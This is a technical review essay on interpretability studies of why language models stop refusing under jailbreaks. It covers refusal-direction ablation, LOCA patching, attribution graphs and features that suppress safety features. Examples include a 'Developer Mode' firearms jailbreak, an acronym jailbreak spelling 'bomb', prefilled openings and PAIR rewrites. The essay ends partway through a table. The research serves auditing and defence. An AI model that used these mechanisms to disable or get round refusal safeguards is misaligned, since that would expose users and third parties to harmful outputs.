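Before researchers tried to explain individual jailbreaks, they looked for something that refusals have in common. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction r, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, controlled behaviour. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. To remove it, they replaced each activation vector h with

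h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. With the direction removed at every layer and token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

Jailbreaks appeared to have a similar effect. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token of a prompt resembled the refusal direction much less when the prompt was a jailbreak.

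In the 2025 study *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. When a model had wrongly accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for requests the model had accepted. The researchers' conference slides give the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 as only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An auditor who restores refusal should therefore check whether the patch restored the recognition of harm or only the response to it.

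It is unclear what the refusal direction represents. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model judged an instruction harmful by requiring it to answer "Certainly" or "No", and they counted "No" as a refusal. A commenter on their online summary objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal.

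There may also be several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. So a direction that restores refusal may not be the one the jailbreak weakened.

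### LOCA, step by step

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduced LOCA to explain why a particular jailbreak worked, which a direction averaged over many prompts cannot do. LOCA searches for a small set of changes to the jailbroken run that restores refusal. Each change affects one concept (a sparse autoencoder feature) at one token.

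Patching normally needs two prompts with the same layout, but a jailbreak may be many times longer than the request it contains. LOCA therefore repeats or skips tokens in the original request to match the jailbreak's length. The markers after the request are the same in both prompts, so they align one to one.

LOCA then measures how far the jailbroken run is from refusing. It compares the probabilities of every possible first token in the two runs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

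D = Σ p_original(t) · log [p_original(t) / p_jailbreak(t)],

which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The aim is to make D as small as possible with few changes.

There are far too many possible changes to test them all. In the example below, the prompt has more than 670 tokens and the dictionary more than 125,000 concepts, which gives roughly 80 million combinations. LOCA estimates their effects with gradients, much as a gradient search estimates the effects of swapping tokens. Let j be the vector at one token of the jailbreak, o the matching vector from the original, v the direction of a concept, and g the gradient of D with respect to j. Copying that concept from the original should change D by about

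(g · v) × ((o − j) · v).

If the concept has strength 0.5 in the jailbreak and 2.0 in the original, and D falls by 0.8 for each unit of increase, the estimated change in D is −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true changes, but they were less accurate in the earliest layer tested.

LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, replacing j with

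j + ((o − j) · v) v,

where v has length one. This sets the concept to its strength in the original and leaves the rest of the vector alone. LOCA then recomputes all the estimates, because one change can alter the effect of the next, and repeats the process up to 20 times.

On average, six to eight changes in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B restored the first token of the original refusal. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, Qwen3-8B ten and Gemma-2-2B twelve, all in later layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. They averaged the gradient over all tokens and chose every change at once. LOCA does neither, and it did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed either improvement. However, the earlier methods were designed for other purposes, and the researchers had to adapt them to explain single jailbreaks.

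LOCA finds a small set of changes, but not necessarily the smallest, because it picks the best single change at each step and can miss a pair that works only together. Like repeated halving of a context, it returns one sufficient set and doesn't look for others.

Surprisingly, LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two requests at random. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety information, so it hardly matters which one supplies the patch. If so, an auditor should not treat a patch as evidence that the jailbreak removed the meaning of one particular word.

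### The "Developer Mode" jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to a prompt that tells the model it is in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to obtain firearms illegally. In layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, two changes restored refusal. The first strengthened a concept usually active after harmful requests, at the token that introduces the assistant's turn, and reduced the divergence to 0.77. The second weakened a concept usually active after requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, and reduced the divergence further to 0.04.

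This suggests that the jailbreak may have weakened the model's response to a harmful request and also made the request look like harmless programming work. If so, the jailbreak changed how the model classified the request, as a research abstract appears to do.

The results for layer 3 are much harder to interpret. LOCA made five changes there, to concepts associated with generic text, website newsletters, chemical companies (twice) and harmless questions. The last change, which strengthened the concept for harmless questions, restored refusal. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that concept. An auditor who looked only at layer 11 would have a simple explanation of the jailbreak, but would not know how the model's early layers led to it.

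### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that restoring refusal is harder. The researchers gave models harmless questions with two options, A and B. One prompt asked for the answer, and another of the same length told the model to withhold it and refuse. The researchers then copied whole activation vectors between the two runs, starting with the last token of the prompt.

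In Qwen2.5-7B, copying one vector from the answering run into the refusing run was enough to release the correct answer every time, although half of these replies also contained words of refusal. Copying one vector the other way never produced a refusal. The researchers then patched more of the final tokens, with these results at layer 16:

| Final tokens patched | Correct answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
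| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 66% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

Patching one token made the model lose half of its correct answers without refusing once, so stopping the answer and producing a refusal are partly separate. Patching more tokens does not always strengthen the effect. Adding a fourth token to the patch removed the effect entirely, and Liu and colleagues could not explain why.

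A control experiment replaced the withholding instruction with an instruction to give the wrong letter. One vector was then enough to switch Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour in both directions, so overriding an answer is not sufficient to produce the asymmetry.

### Where in the prompt refusal forms

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for places where patching activations could make a model refuse. They paired prompts that differed in one harmful word, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake, and copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one.

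Over 40 pairs, patches at the harmful word itself worked from the early layers onwards. The token just after it had almost no effect in early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the end of the prompt. In a larger test with Llama-3.2-3B, patching the token after the harmful word produced refusals in more than 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% for the last token. (Each patch covered three neighbouring layers.)

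The question about the bomb is so short that the token after the harmful word is also the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal. Some of these patches may therefore insert a signal that the request is harmful, which later layers turn into a refusal. The experiment also creates a refusal in a harmless prompt, which differs from restoring one that a jailbreak has removed.

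Hu and colleagues found a trace of the original refusal in jailbroken prompts. Measuring a refusal direction at the last token detected only 0.4% of attacks with gibberish suffixes in Llama-3.1-8B and 0% in Qwen2.5-7B. A detector that used many tokens across the middle layers caught 85% and 88%, because the suffix could suppress the signal at the end of the prompt but not at earlier tokens. A simple classifier also caught 64% and 83%, so the more elaborate detector improved detection by less than the first comparison suggests.

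### The measure, the model or the task

LOCA restored refusal with about six small changes, while Liu and colleagues had to replace three whole vectors. These results conflict less than they seem to, because LOCA's changes can together be as spread out as the whole-vector patches. LOCA could make changes at any token in the prompt, and in the Developer Mode example its five changes at layer 3 fell on five different tokens.

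The measures of refusal also differ. LOCA's main test requires only the first token of the original refusal, whereas Liu and colleagues searched the whole reply for words of refusal. As a check, Kumar and Ahuja had a judge read complete replies to 50 jailbreaks of the Llama model after 20 changes. LOCA still did better than the earlier methods, but this does not show that six changes are enough for a full refusal.

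The choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, Liu and colleagues restored refusal in 17% of cases with a single vector, the highest rate in any of their seven models. But the location of refusal does vary with training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used three methods to train the same base version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse. After ordinary training on example answers, the largest effect came from one attention component that lowered refusal. After training on written reasoning, it came from a late-layer MLP that raised refusal. After training on preferences between answers, the effect was spread over many MLPs. Auditors therefore can't assume that the components that affect refusal in one version of a model will be the same in another.

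The task probably matters most. A jailbreak usually still contains the harmful request, so the model may need only a few corrections to react to it. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the prompt the model answered contained a harmless question and no reason to refuse, so the patch had to supply the whole refusal. They also tested 66 more natural harmful prompts, chosen because the model's behaviour on them was stable. Patching restored refusal in 45% of them at layer 16 and in none at layer 26.

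However, some evidence from a real jailbreak supports the need for wide patches. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a small Qwen model whose answer had been started for it with a few agreeable words, which lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Adding the harm direction to the first half of the response window raised refusal to 42%, compared with 9% when it was added at a single token and 6% when it was added to the second half. A direct comparison would apply LOCA to Liu and colleagues' pairs of prompts and judge the complete replies.

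### First words and unnatural activations

First-token measures fail when a refusal and a compliant answer begin with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja describe a jailbreak that makes the model begin with a refusal and then answer as its "Developer Mode" self. The plain refusal and the jailbroken answer both begin with "I", so LOCA has almost no difference to reduce. The first words matched in 10% of their eligible Llama pairs and 5.5% of their eligible Gemma-2 pairs. Hu and colleagues found that patched runs began with "I'm", as a refusal would, but continued with "happy". An auditor can use the first token to screen patches, but should read whole answers before concluding that refusal has returned.

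A patched run may also combine activations that would never otherwise occur together, so the model may refuse because the patch disrupted its computation rather than because it restored what the jailbreak removed. Kwon found that replacing the activations at the start of the response with average activations from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases. But average activations from harmless prompts, used as a control, did the same at every layer, so the effect did not depend on the prompts being harmful.

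Smaller patches passed stricter controls. In one setting, adding only the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. Copying in the model's own state from a refusal restored it in 74%, compared with 0% for a random control. An auditor can run a similar control by patching from an unrelated harmless prompt. It also helps to use a contrastive pair of equal length, so that the auditor doesn't have to stretch one prompt to fit the other.

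Even a patch that passes these controls does not prove that an inhibitor suppressed refusal. Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the response to the agreeable opening in a model without safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening therefore seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, which requires no component that suppresses refusal. To identify an inhibitor, an auditor has to trace what lowers a safety feature, for example through negative attribution edges, and test whether restoring that feature restores refusal.

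### Side effects

A change to the activations may also make a model refuse requests that it should answer. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 harmful answers from eight open models, 50 from each. For every failure, they generated 19 variants of the harmful request and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. They then tested four methods for restoring refusal, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

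| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Change in general knowledge score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

CAST barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test but made it refuse many more harmless requests. A developer who checked only the general score would have missed this. The damage also depends on the model. With AlphaSteer, a small Qwen model refused 92.5% of the harmful requests and answered 94.2% of the harmless ones.

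*PatchBench* calls these methods patching, but they push activations along a direction instead of copying them from another run, so the figures don't measure the side effects of LOCA. They do suggest checking any explanation that patching produces by applying the same change to harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak. If the model refuses those too, the auditor has probably found a general way to cause refusals, not the particular thing that the jailbreak removed.

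### Starting from a known context

To use patching, an auditor must already have a context that disables refusal and a comparable run in which the model refuses. Patching cannot find that context, and the locations it identifies for one jailbreak may not apply to another. *HARC* reports that different classes of attack had different effects on the harm and refusal signals.

Auditors can still use the results to decide where to search next. In the Developer Mode example, part of the explanation was a concept associated with requests for code. An auditor could use gradients to generate fluent text that activates this concept, place the text before other harmful requests, and measure whether the model refuses less often. Ordinary programming conversations are also worth testing because they may activate the same concept without anyone intending a jailbreak.

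## Attribution graphs and the features that inhibit a default refusal

Patching can show where a model lost its refusal, but not what removed it. To investigate the cause, researchers draw an *attribution graph*, which records how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later ones while the model processed a prompt.

### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method for building attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a transcoder to stand in for all the model's MLPs. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. One feature can then replace a chain of near-duplicates, which makes the graph easier to follow.

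For a small 18-layer model, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token from earlier ones. The substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

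Each contribution is an edge. In the simplest case, where no information moves between tokens, the edge from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ),

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is the vector that s adds to the residual stream, and eₜ is the vector with which t detects its pattern. The product dₛ · eₜ is the same for every prompt. Multiplying it by the activation gives the effect on this one.

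With a negative edge, s reduces the input to t. As in the earlier example of the feature for dangerous chemicals, t turns off only if its total input drops below the threshold. Otherwise it stays active, but more weakly.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes with little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and follow the main paths from the prompt to the answer.

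An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute model used to build it may reach the same output through a different mechanism. To test the graph, researchers change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as predicted. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence of the earlier feature on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers after the change.

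### The "can't answer" features

The clearest known inhibitor affects honesty rather than the refusal of harmful requests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it apologised for being unable to answer. When the researchers gave it the question as a sentence to complete, outside the chat format, it answered "Pickleball".

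In the graph, the apology traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any chat activated them, and so did features for unfamiliar names. Declining to answer therefore seems to be the model's default in conversation, and something has to suppress it before the model can state a fact.

For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features for known people and known answers inhibited them, as shown by negative edges in the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues activated these inhibitory features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

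Other tests fitted the graph less well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' natural activity to have an effect, which suggests that the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

The inhibitors can respond to a name even when the model cannot recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, but when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not name one. Several of the known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though less than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

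In this case, a familiar name was enough to stop the model from admitting it didn't know the answer. An auditor with only black-box access could look for the same failure by asking for obscure facts about people of varying fame and checking whether the model makes up answers more often for the famous ones.

### Known and unknown names in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related features in open models. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether Google's Gemma 2 models could recall facts about them. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones.

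The researchers then asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered them only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were smaller in a larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

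An unfamiliar name was a strong cause of refusal in Gemma, but activating the corresponding features in Haiku was not enough to cause refusal. Both the models and the interventions differed. In Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the residual stream, so their results show what the feature can do when strongly amplified, not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

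A default refusal suppressed by an inhibitor may also be only one of several arrangements. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. Just before each reply, they compared the most likely opening for an answer with the most likely opening for an admission of ignorance. The model favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that pushed towards abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

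An auditor looking for an inhibitor in such a model might not find one, because admitting ignorance was never the default. But the components do not divide neatly into the two kinds. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components they had labelled as promoting answers, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% compared with 3.4%). These components seem to help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as promote answers.

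### A request that the model did not recognise

Refusing a harmful request works differently from declining to answer about an unknown person. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku directly how to make a bomb, features for the weapon and for making things together activated features for dangerous requests, then for harmful requests in general, and finally for refusal. A context can prevent this refusal by blocking one of these steps, even if no feature inhibits the refusal.

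The researchers studied a jailbreak in which the user hid a word in the initials of a harmless phrase, then asked Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and refused only in the next sentence.

The graph suggested that the model wrote the word without first understanding it. Separate features each contributed letters to the output, but the model did not combine them into the concept of a bomb beforehand. Even after it wrote the word, features for bombs and for a how-to request were active separately, while the features for *making* a bomb were not active. Two features related to harm or refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of their level for the direct request. The model connected the weapon with the request only once it had restated the request in its own answer.

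To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the missing features as soon as the model had written the word. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%. However, they set the missing feature to ten times its later activation, so its natural strength may not have been enough.

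The model therefore failed to refuse at first because it had not recognised what was being asked, not because refusal was inhibited. The features that lead to refusal were inactive because they received too little input, and removing an inhibitor would not have changed that. Recognition alone did not stop the answer either, since the model had only about a 5% chance of turning to a refusal just after restating the request. It mostly finished the sentence first, much as a model continues an answer that someone else has begun.

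The same case shows why an auditor should not treat every negative edge near a refusal as a sign of a disabled safeguard. Some refusal features made the model less likely to continue with "However" because they promoted a more direct refusal beginning with "I".

### Rerouting or suppression in Llama-2

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution graphs across 30 pairs of prompts for Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023. Each pair contained a harmless request and an attempted jailbreak. Only 4 of the jailbreaks succeeded.

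Wagle and colleagues measured *rerouting* by taking the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, multiplying the edge weights along each one, and calculating how much the products changed in the jailbreak's graph. They measured *suppression* by counting the features that lost more than half their activity. Rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with jailbreak success (95% interval 0.19 to 0.72), while suppression had a correlation of −0.13. In 23 of the 30 pairs, no feature lost more than half its activity. The researchers conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass safety features more than they switch them off.

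The experiment could hardly have found suppressed safety features, though. One harmless prompt asked about cooking techniques, which gives a model no reason to refuse. Features that lead to refusal would probably be inactive on such a prompt, so a jailbreak could not suppress them. A fairer test would compare a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbroken version of the same request. The graphs also covered at most the first ten layers, although the researchers' analysis suggests that later layers matter for safety.

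The evidence for rerouting is stronger within one type of attack. All four successes were among the 11 prompts that led from a harmless topic to a harmful one, and they had the four highest rerouting scores in that group. If the scores were unrelated to success, the chance of this would be 1 in 330. But the researchers' automatic sorting had put one of the successes in another group, and they moved it after seeing the results. With only four successes, one wrong label could also change the result, and one of the four answers opened like a refusal, although the researchers report that it went on to give technical content.

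A larger test, on 500 more pairs, could not settle the question because the two prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics and their graphs shared no paths. The rerouting score was therefore zero for every pair, whether or not the jailbreak worked.

An intervention also failed to confirm the explanation. For each successful jailbreak, the researchers switched off the three strongest newly active features, and the model still did not refuse. These features accounted for only about 15% of the new activity, so the test was weak. Still, the result contradicts the abstract's claim that targeted interventions made the model more robust. The study gives a reason to examine jailbreaks that shift topic gradually, but four successes are far too few to show how jailbreaks work in general.

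### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains at most one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes led Llama-3.1-8B to give dangerous advice about medication. They used the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, grouped neurons with similar roles automatically, and had language models describe the groups. They then switched off each group or doubled its activity on the original prompt. Without these interventions, the model gave harmful advice on that prompt 28% of the time.

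| Group of neurons | Correlation with harmful advice across variants | Harmful advice with group off | Harmful advice with group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety response to mentions of pills | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Response to a scornful word in the prompt | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |

The first two groups behaved as their correlations suggested, but the third did not. Switching it off eliminated harmful advice on the original prompt, even though it contributed less in variants that produced more harmful advice. An auditor who relied on that correlation would have mistaken the group for a safeguard. Arora and colleagues think it supports following instructions in general. Switching off the first group raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model.

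Automation makes studies of this size more practical. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping that researchers usually do by hand. On questions that required an intermediate step, such as finding a city's state before naming the state's capital, it identified that step in 97 of 100 graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for drawing graphs of popular open models, so auditors outside the company can use the method.

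### What a graph leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing a path backwards stops when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for auditing, because many jailbreaks use unusual text. In the Llama-2 study, removing the error nodes increased the divergence from the original model's predictions from 0.0014 to about 47, so the features alone evidently reproduced the model very poorly.

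Freezing attention hides a different part of the computation. On one multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. This omission also matters for inhibitors, because a graph with frozen attention would not show an effect that Ferrando and colleagues found. The unknown-name feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name, and so retrieve fewer facts about it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

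A standard graph contains only active features, which is its most important limitation for finding inhibitors. On the Jordan question, the "can't answer" features mattered because they were inactive, so the graph left them out. The researchers knew to look for them because they had seen them active on the Batkin question. An auditor can make the same comparison with any contrastive pair, as long as the safety behaviour still appears on one of the prompts.

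Averaging over many prompts does not solve this. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the general connection between two features as

(dₛ · eₜ) × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ],

where E is an average over a large body of text. The formula gives little weight to features that are seldom active together, which removes many meaningless connections. But if s silences t every time it is active, the product aₛ aₜ is always zero, and so is the estimate. The more reliably a feature inhibits another, the less likely this average is to reveal it.

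## Safety features held silent by other features

Most of the inactive features that an attribution graph leaves out are inactive because nothing in the prompt activates them. A few may be inactive because another feature suppresses them, as the fiction feature suppressed the dangerous-chemicals feature in the earlier example. These few matter to an auditor because they could explain why a model that normally refuses has complied.

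Besides comparing pairs of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suggested switching off active features to see which inactive ones are "one ablation away" from becoming active. Researchers have since tried versions of both methods.

### From thousands of features to fifty

Swain and Dutta start with features that are active when a model refuses, then check whether a jailbreak silences them. They gave 86,157 prompts from a public collection to each of five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled each result as benign, a refusal or a successful jailbreak.

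The researchers scored each feature by multiplying its mean activation by the number of prompts on which it was active, separately for refused and benign prompts. They kept features that were active on at least ten refused prompts and scored at least 1.5 times higher on refused prompts than on benign ones. Ranking by mean activation alone had favoured features that were very active on one to three prompts, and ranking by frequency alone had favoured general-purpose features. From the remaining features, the researchers took the 50 with the largest difference in mean activation relative to how much activation usually varied between prompts. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced 35,831 features to 50 in under a minute.

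The filter cannot find a safety feature that other features suppress on almost every prompt, because such a feature is rarely active when the model refuses.

Next, the researchers set each candidate feature to zero and reran up to 100 prompts that the model had refused while the feature was active. They defined a feature's *criticality* as the share of these refusals that turned into compliance. This step took about 12 minutes per feature on Qwen3-8B, or ten hours for all 50.

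Depending on the model, between 78% and 100% of the candidates flipped at least one refusal. This is a weak test, because if the judge mislabelled just 1% of refusals as compliance, a feature with no effect would still have a 63% chance of passing in 100 trials. But such mistakes can't explain the highest rates, which ranged from 54% in Qwen3-8B to 82.5% in Gemma-3-4B.

Two of the five models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, are base models, which continue text and were not trained to follow instructions. When the researchers asked Gemma-2-2B to disclose medical data about participants in a charity marathon, it continued with details about the event, and this counted as a refusal. In several published examples, switching off a feature only replaced one irrelevant continuation with another. The results from the three instruction-tuned models are better evidence.

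### Drive, suppression and criticality

To rank the features that passed, Swain and Dutta combine criticality with two measurements that they can make even when a feature is inactive. The *drive* is how closely the residual stream matches the pattern that the feature detects,

α = e · r,

where e is the feature's encoder vector and r is the residual stream averaged over the prompt. The *suppression* is the total strength of the negative edges from active features,

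γ = Σ |wₛ| · aₛ,

where wₛ is the negative edge from feature s, computed from the model's weights as in an attribution graph, and aₛ is the mean activation of s.

The researchers average both quantities over the refused prompts and standardise them. They subtract the mean for all the features that passed and divide by the standard deviation, so a value of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above average. The score is

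standardised drive × standardised suppression × criticality.

A feature with a drive of 1.2, a suppression of 0.8 and a criticality of 0.5 scores 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48.

According to the study, the score is high only when all three conditions hold. But a feature with a drive of −1.2 and a suppression of −0.8 also scores 0.48, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The input drives this feature less than most, and other features suppress it less than most, so it should rank near the bottom.

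Both values are below average for 17 of the 30 features in the top ten lists for Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For example, one Gemma-3-4B feature has a score of −0.719 × −0.684 × 0.717 = 0.353.

Requiring both values to be positive would fix this but would also discard some of the features that jailbreaks affect most. In Gemma-3-4B, the three tested features that lost the most activation under a jailbreak all had below-average drive and suppression. Perhaps this is because the researchers measured suppression on refused prompts. A feature that is barely suppressed when the model refuses has more activation to lose under a jailbreak. If so, high suppression on refused prompts is the wrong criterion for finding these features.

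The drive term is also flawed because it already includes the effect of suppressors, which add their output to the residual stream. In the earlier example, the request drove the chemicals feature to 3 and the fiction feature subtracted 2.5, so the formula would give a drive of 0.5. A strongly suppressed feature can therefore look as though the input barely drives it. Adding the suppression back would give a better estimate of how strongly the input would have driven the feature by itself.

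The measurements contain information that activations lack. In Gemma-2-2B, a simple classifier given one refused prompt and one benign prompt ranked them correctly 78.8% of the time using the score's components for the 50 candidates, and 65.7% of the time using the candidates' activations. Some of this advantage may arise because an inactive feature's activation is always zero, while its drive still varies from prompt to prompt.

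### What happens under a jailbreak

To see whether jailbreaks silence these features, Swain and Dutta used PAIR to rewrite refused prompts until the model complied. The rewrites changed the framing, usually to fiction, technical documentation or education, but kept the request. The Llama-2 study by Wagle and colleagues did not compare refused prompts with jailbroken versions of them.

| Model | Candidates that flipped at least one refusal | Highest criticality | Tested features that lost activation under the jailbreak | Of these, features with more suppression |
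|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (base) | 47 of 50 | 81% | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | 50 of 50 | 73% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50 of 50 | 79% | 8 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39 of 50 | 82.5% | 6 of 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 of 50 | 54% | 6 of 10 | 6 |

Suppression of the top features in the instruction-tuned models rose two- to fourfold. In the clearest case, a Qwen3-1.7B feature received four times as much suppression and lost 80% of its activation.

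Three of the 30 features tested in these models were exceptions, because their activation and suppression changed in the same direction. One Gemma-3-4B feature lost 14% of its activation although its suppression fell slightly. Another Gemma-3-4B feature and one in Qwen3-8B became more active although their suppression rose by 1.3 and 1.7 times, respectively. The most critical feature in Gemma-3-4B became 16% more active under the jailbreak, while its suppression fell. Refusal can therefore depend heavily on a feature that the jailbreak does not suppress.

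The explanation fits the base model Gemma-2-2B much less well. Suppression rose by a factor of 3.2 to 6.6 for all ten features, but only three lost activation. One feature's activation did not change, although its suppression rose by a factor of 4.7. Swain and Dutta suggest that some of these features become active only while the model is writing, and that others respond to the longer, more structured text of the rewrites.

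The score ranks the tested features well, and its rank correlation with the loss of activation is between 0.89 and 0.95 in each instruction-tuned model. In Qwen3-8B, where the correlation is 0.90, none of the score's three components exceeds 0.67 alone. However, the published comparison omits the four highest-scoring features in Gemma-3-4B, including one with a score of 9.8, and the second to fourth highest in Qwen3-1.7B. It covers the actual top ten only in Qwen3-8B.

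Prompt length may also explain some of the lost activation, since the study averages activation over the whole prompt. Suppose a feature is active on 10 tokens of a 20-token request. If a jailbreak adds 80 tokens that do not activate the feature, its average activation falls by 80% even if nothing suppresses it. Length alone would not make suppression rise, because suppression is also averaged over the prompt.

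*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the tokens of the request, with and without jailbreak text around them. The request must appear word for word in both prompts, so the training pairs exclude attacks that reword it. The method shows which features a context changes but does not trace the cause.

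Tracing the cause matters because a safety feature can also lose activation when its input weakens. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features for particular harms drive separate refusal features. When the researchers weakened the harm features, the refusal features had a suppression rate of 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. A jailbreak that hides the harm could therefore silence refusal features without any inhibitor. An auditor would have to measure how much a jailbreak changes both the positive and negative edges of a feature to tell the two explanations apart.

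PAIR succeeded in 182 of 503 attempts on Gemma-2-2B, and the 321 failed rewrites would be another useful control. If suppression rose just as much in those, it could not be what made the others succeed.

### Turning the suppressors up and down

Swain and Dutta provide the best evidence that suppression can cause compliance. They took refused prompts and, without changing them, multiplied the activation of every feature that suppressed the chosen safety feature.

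| Change | Safety feature's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
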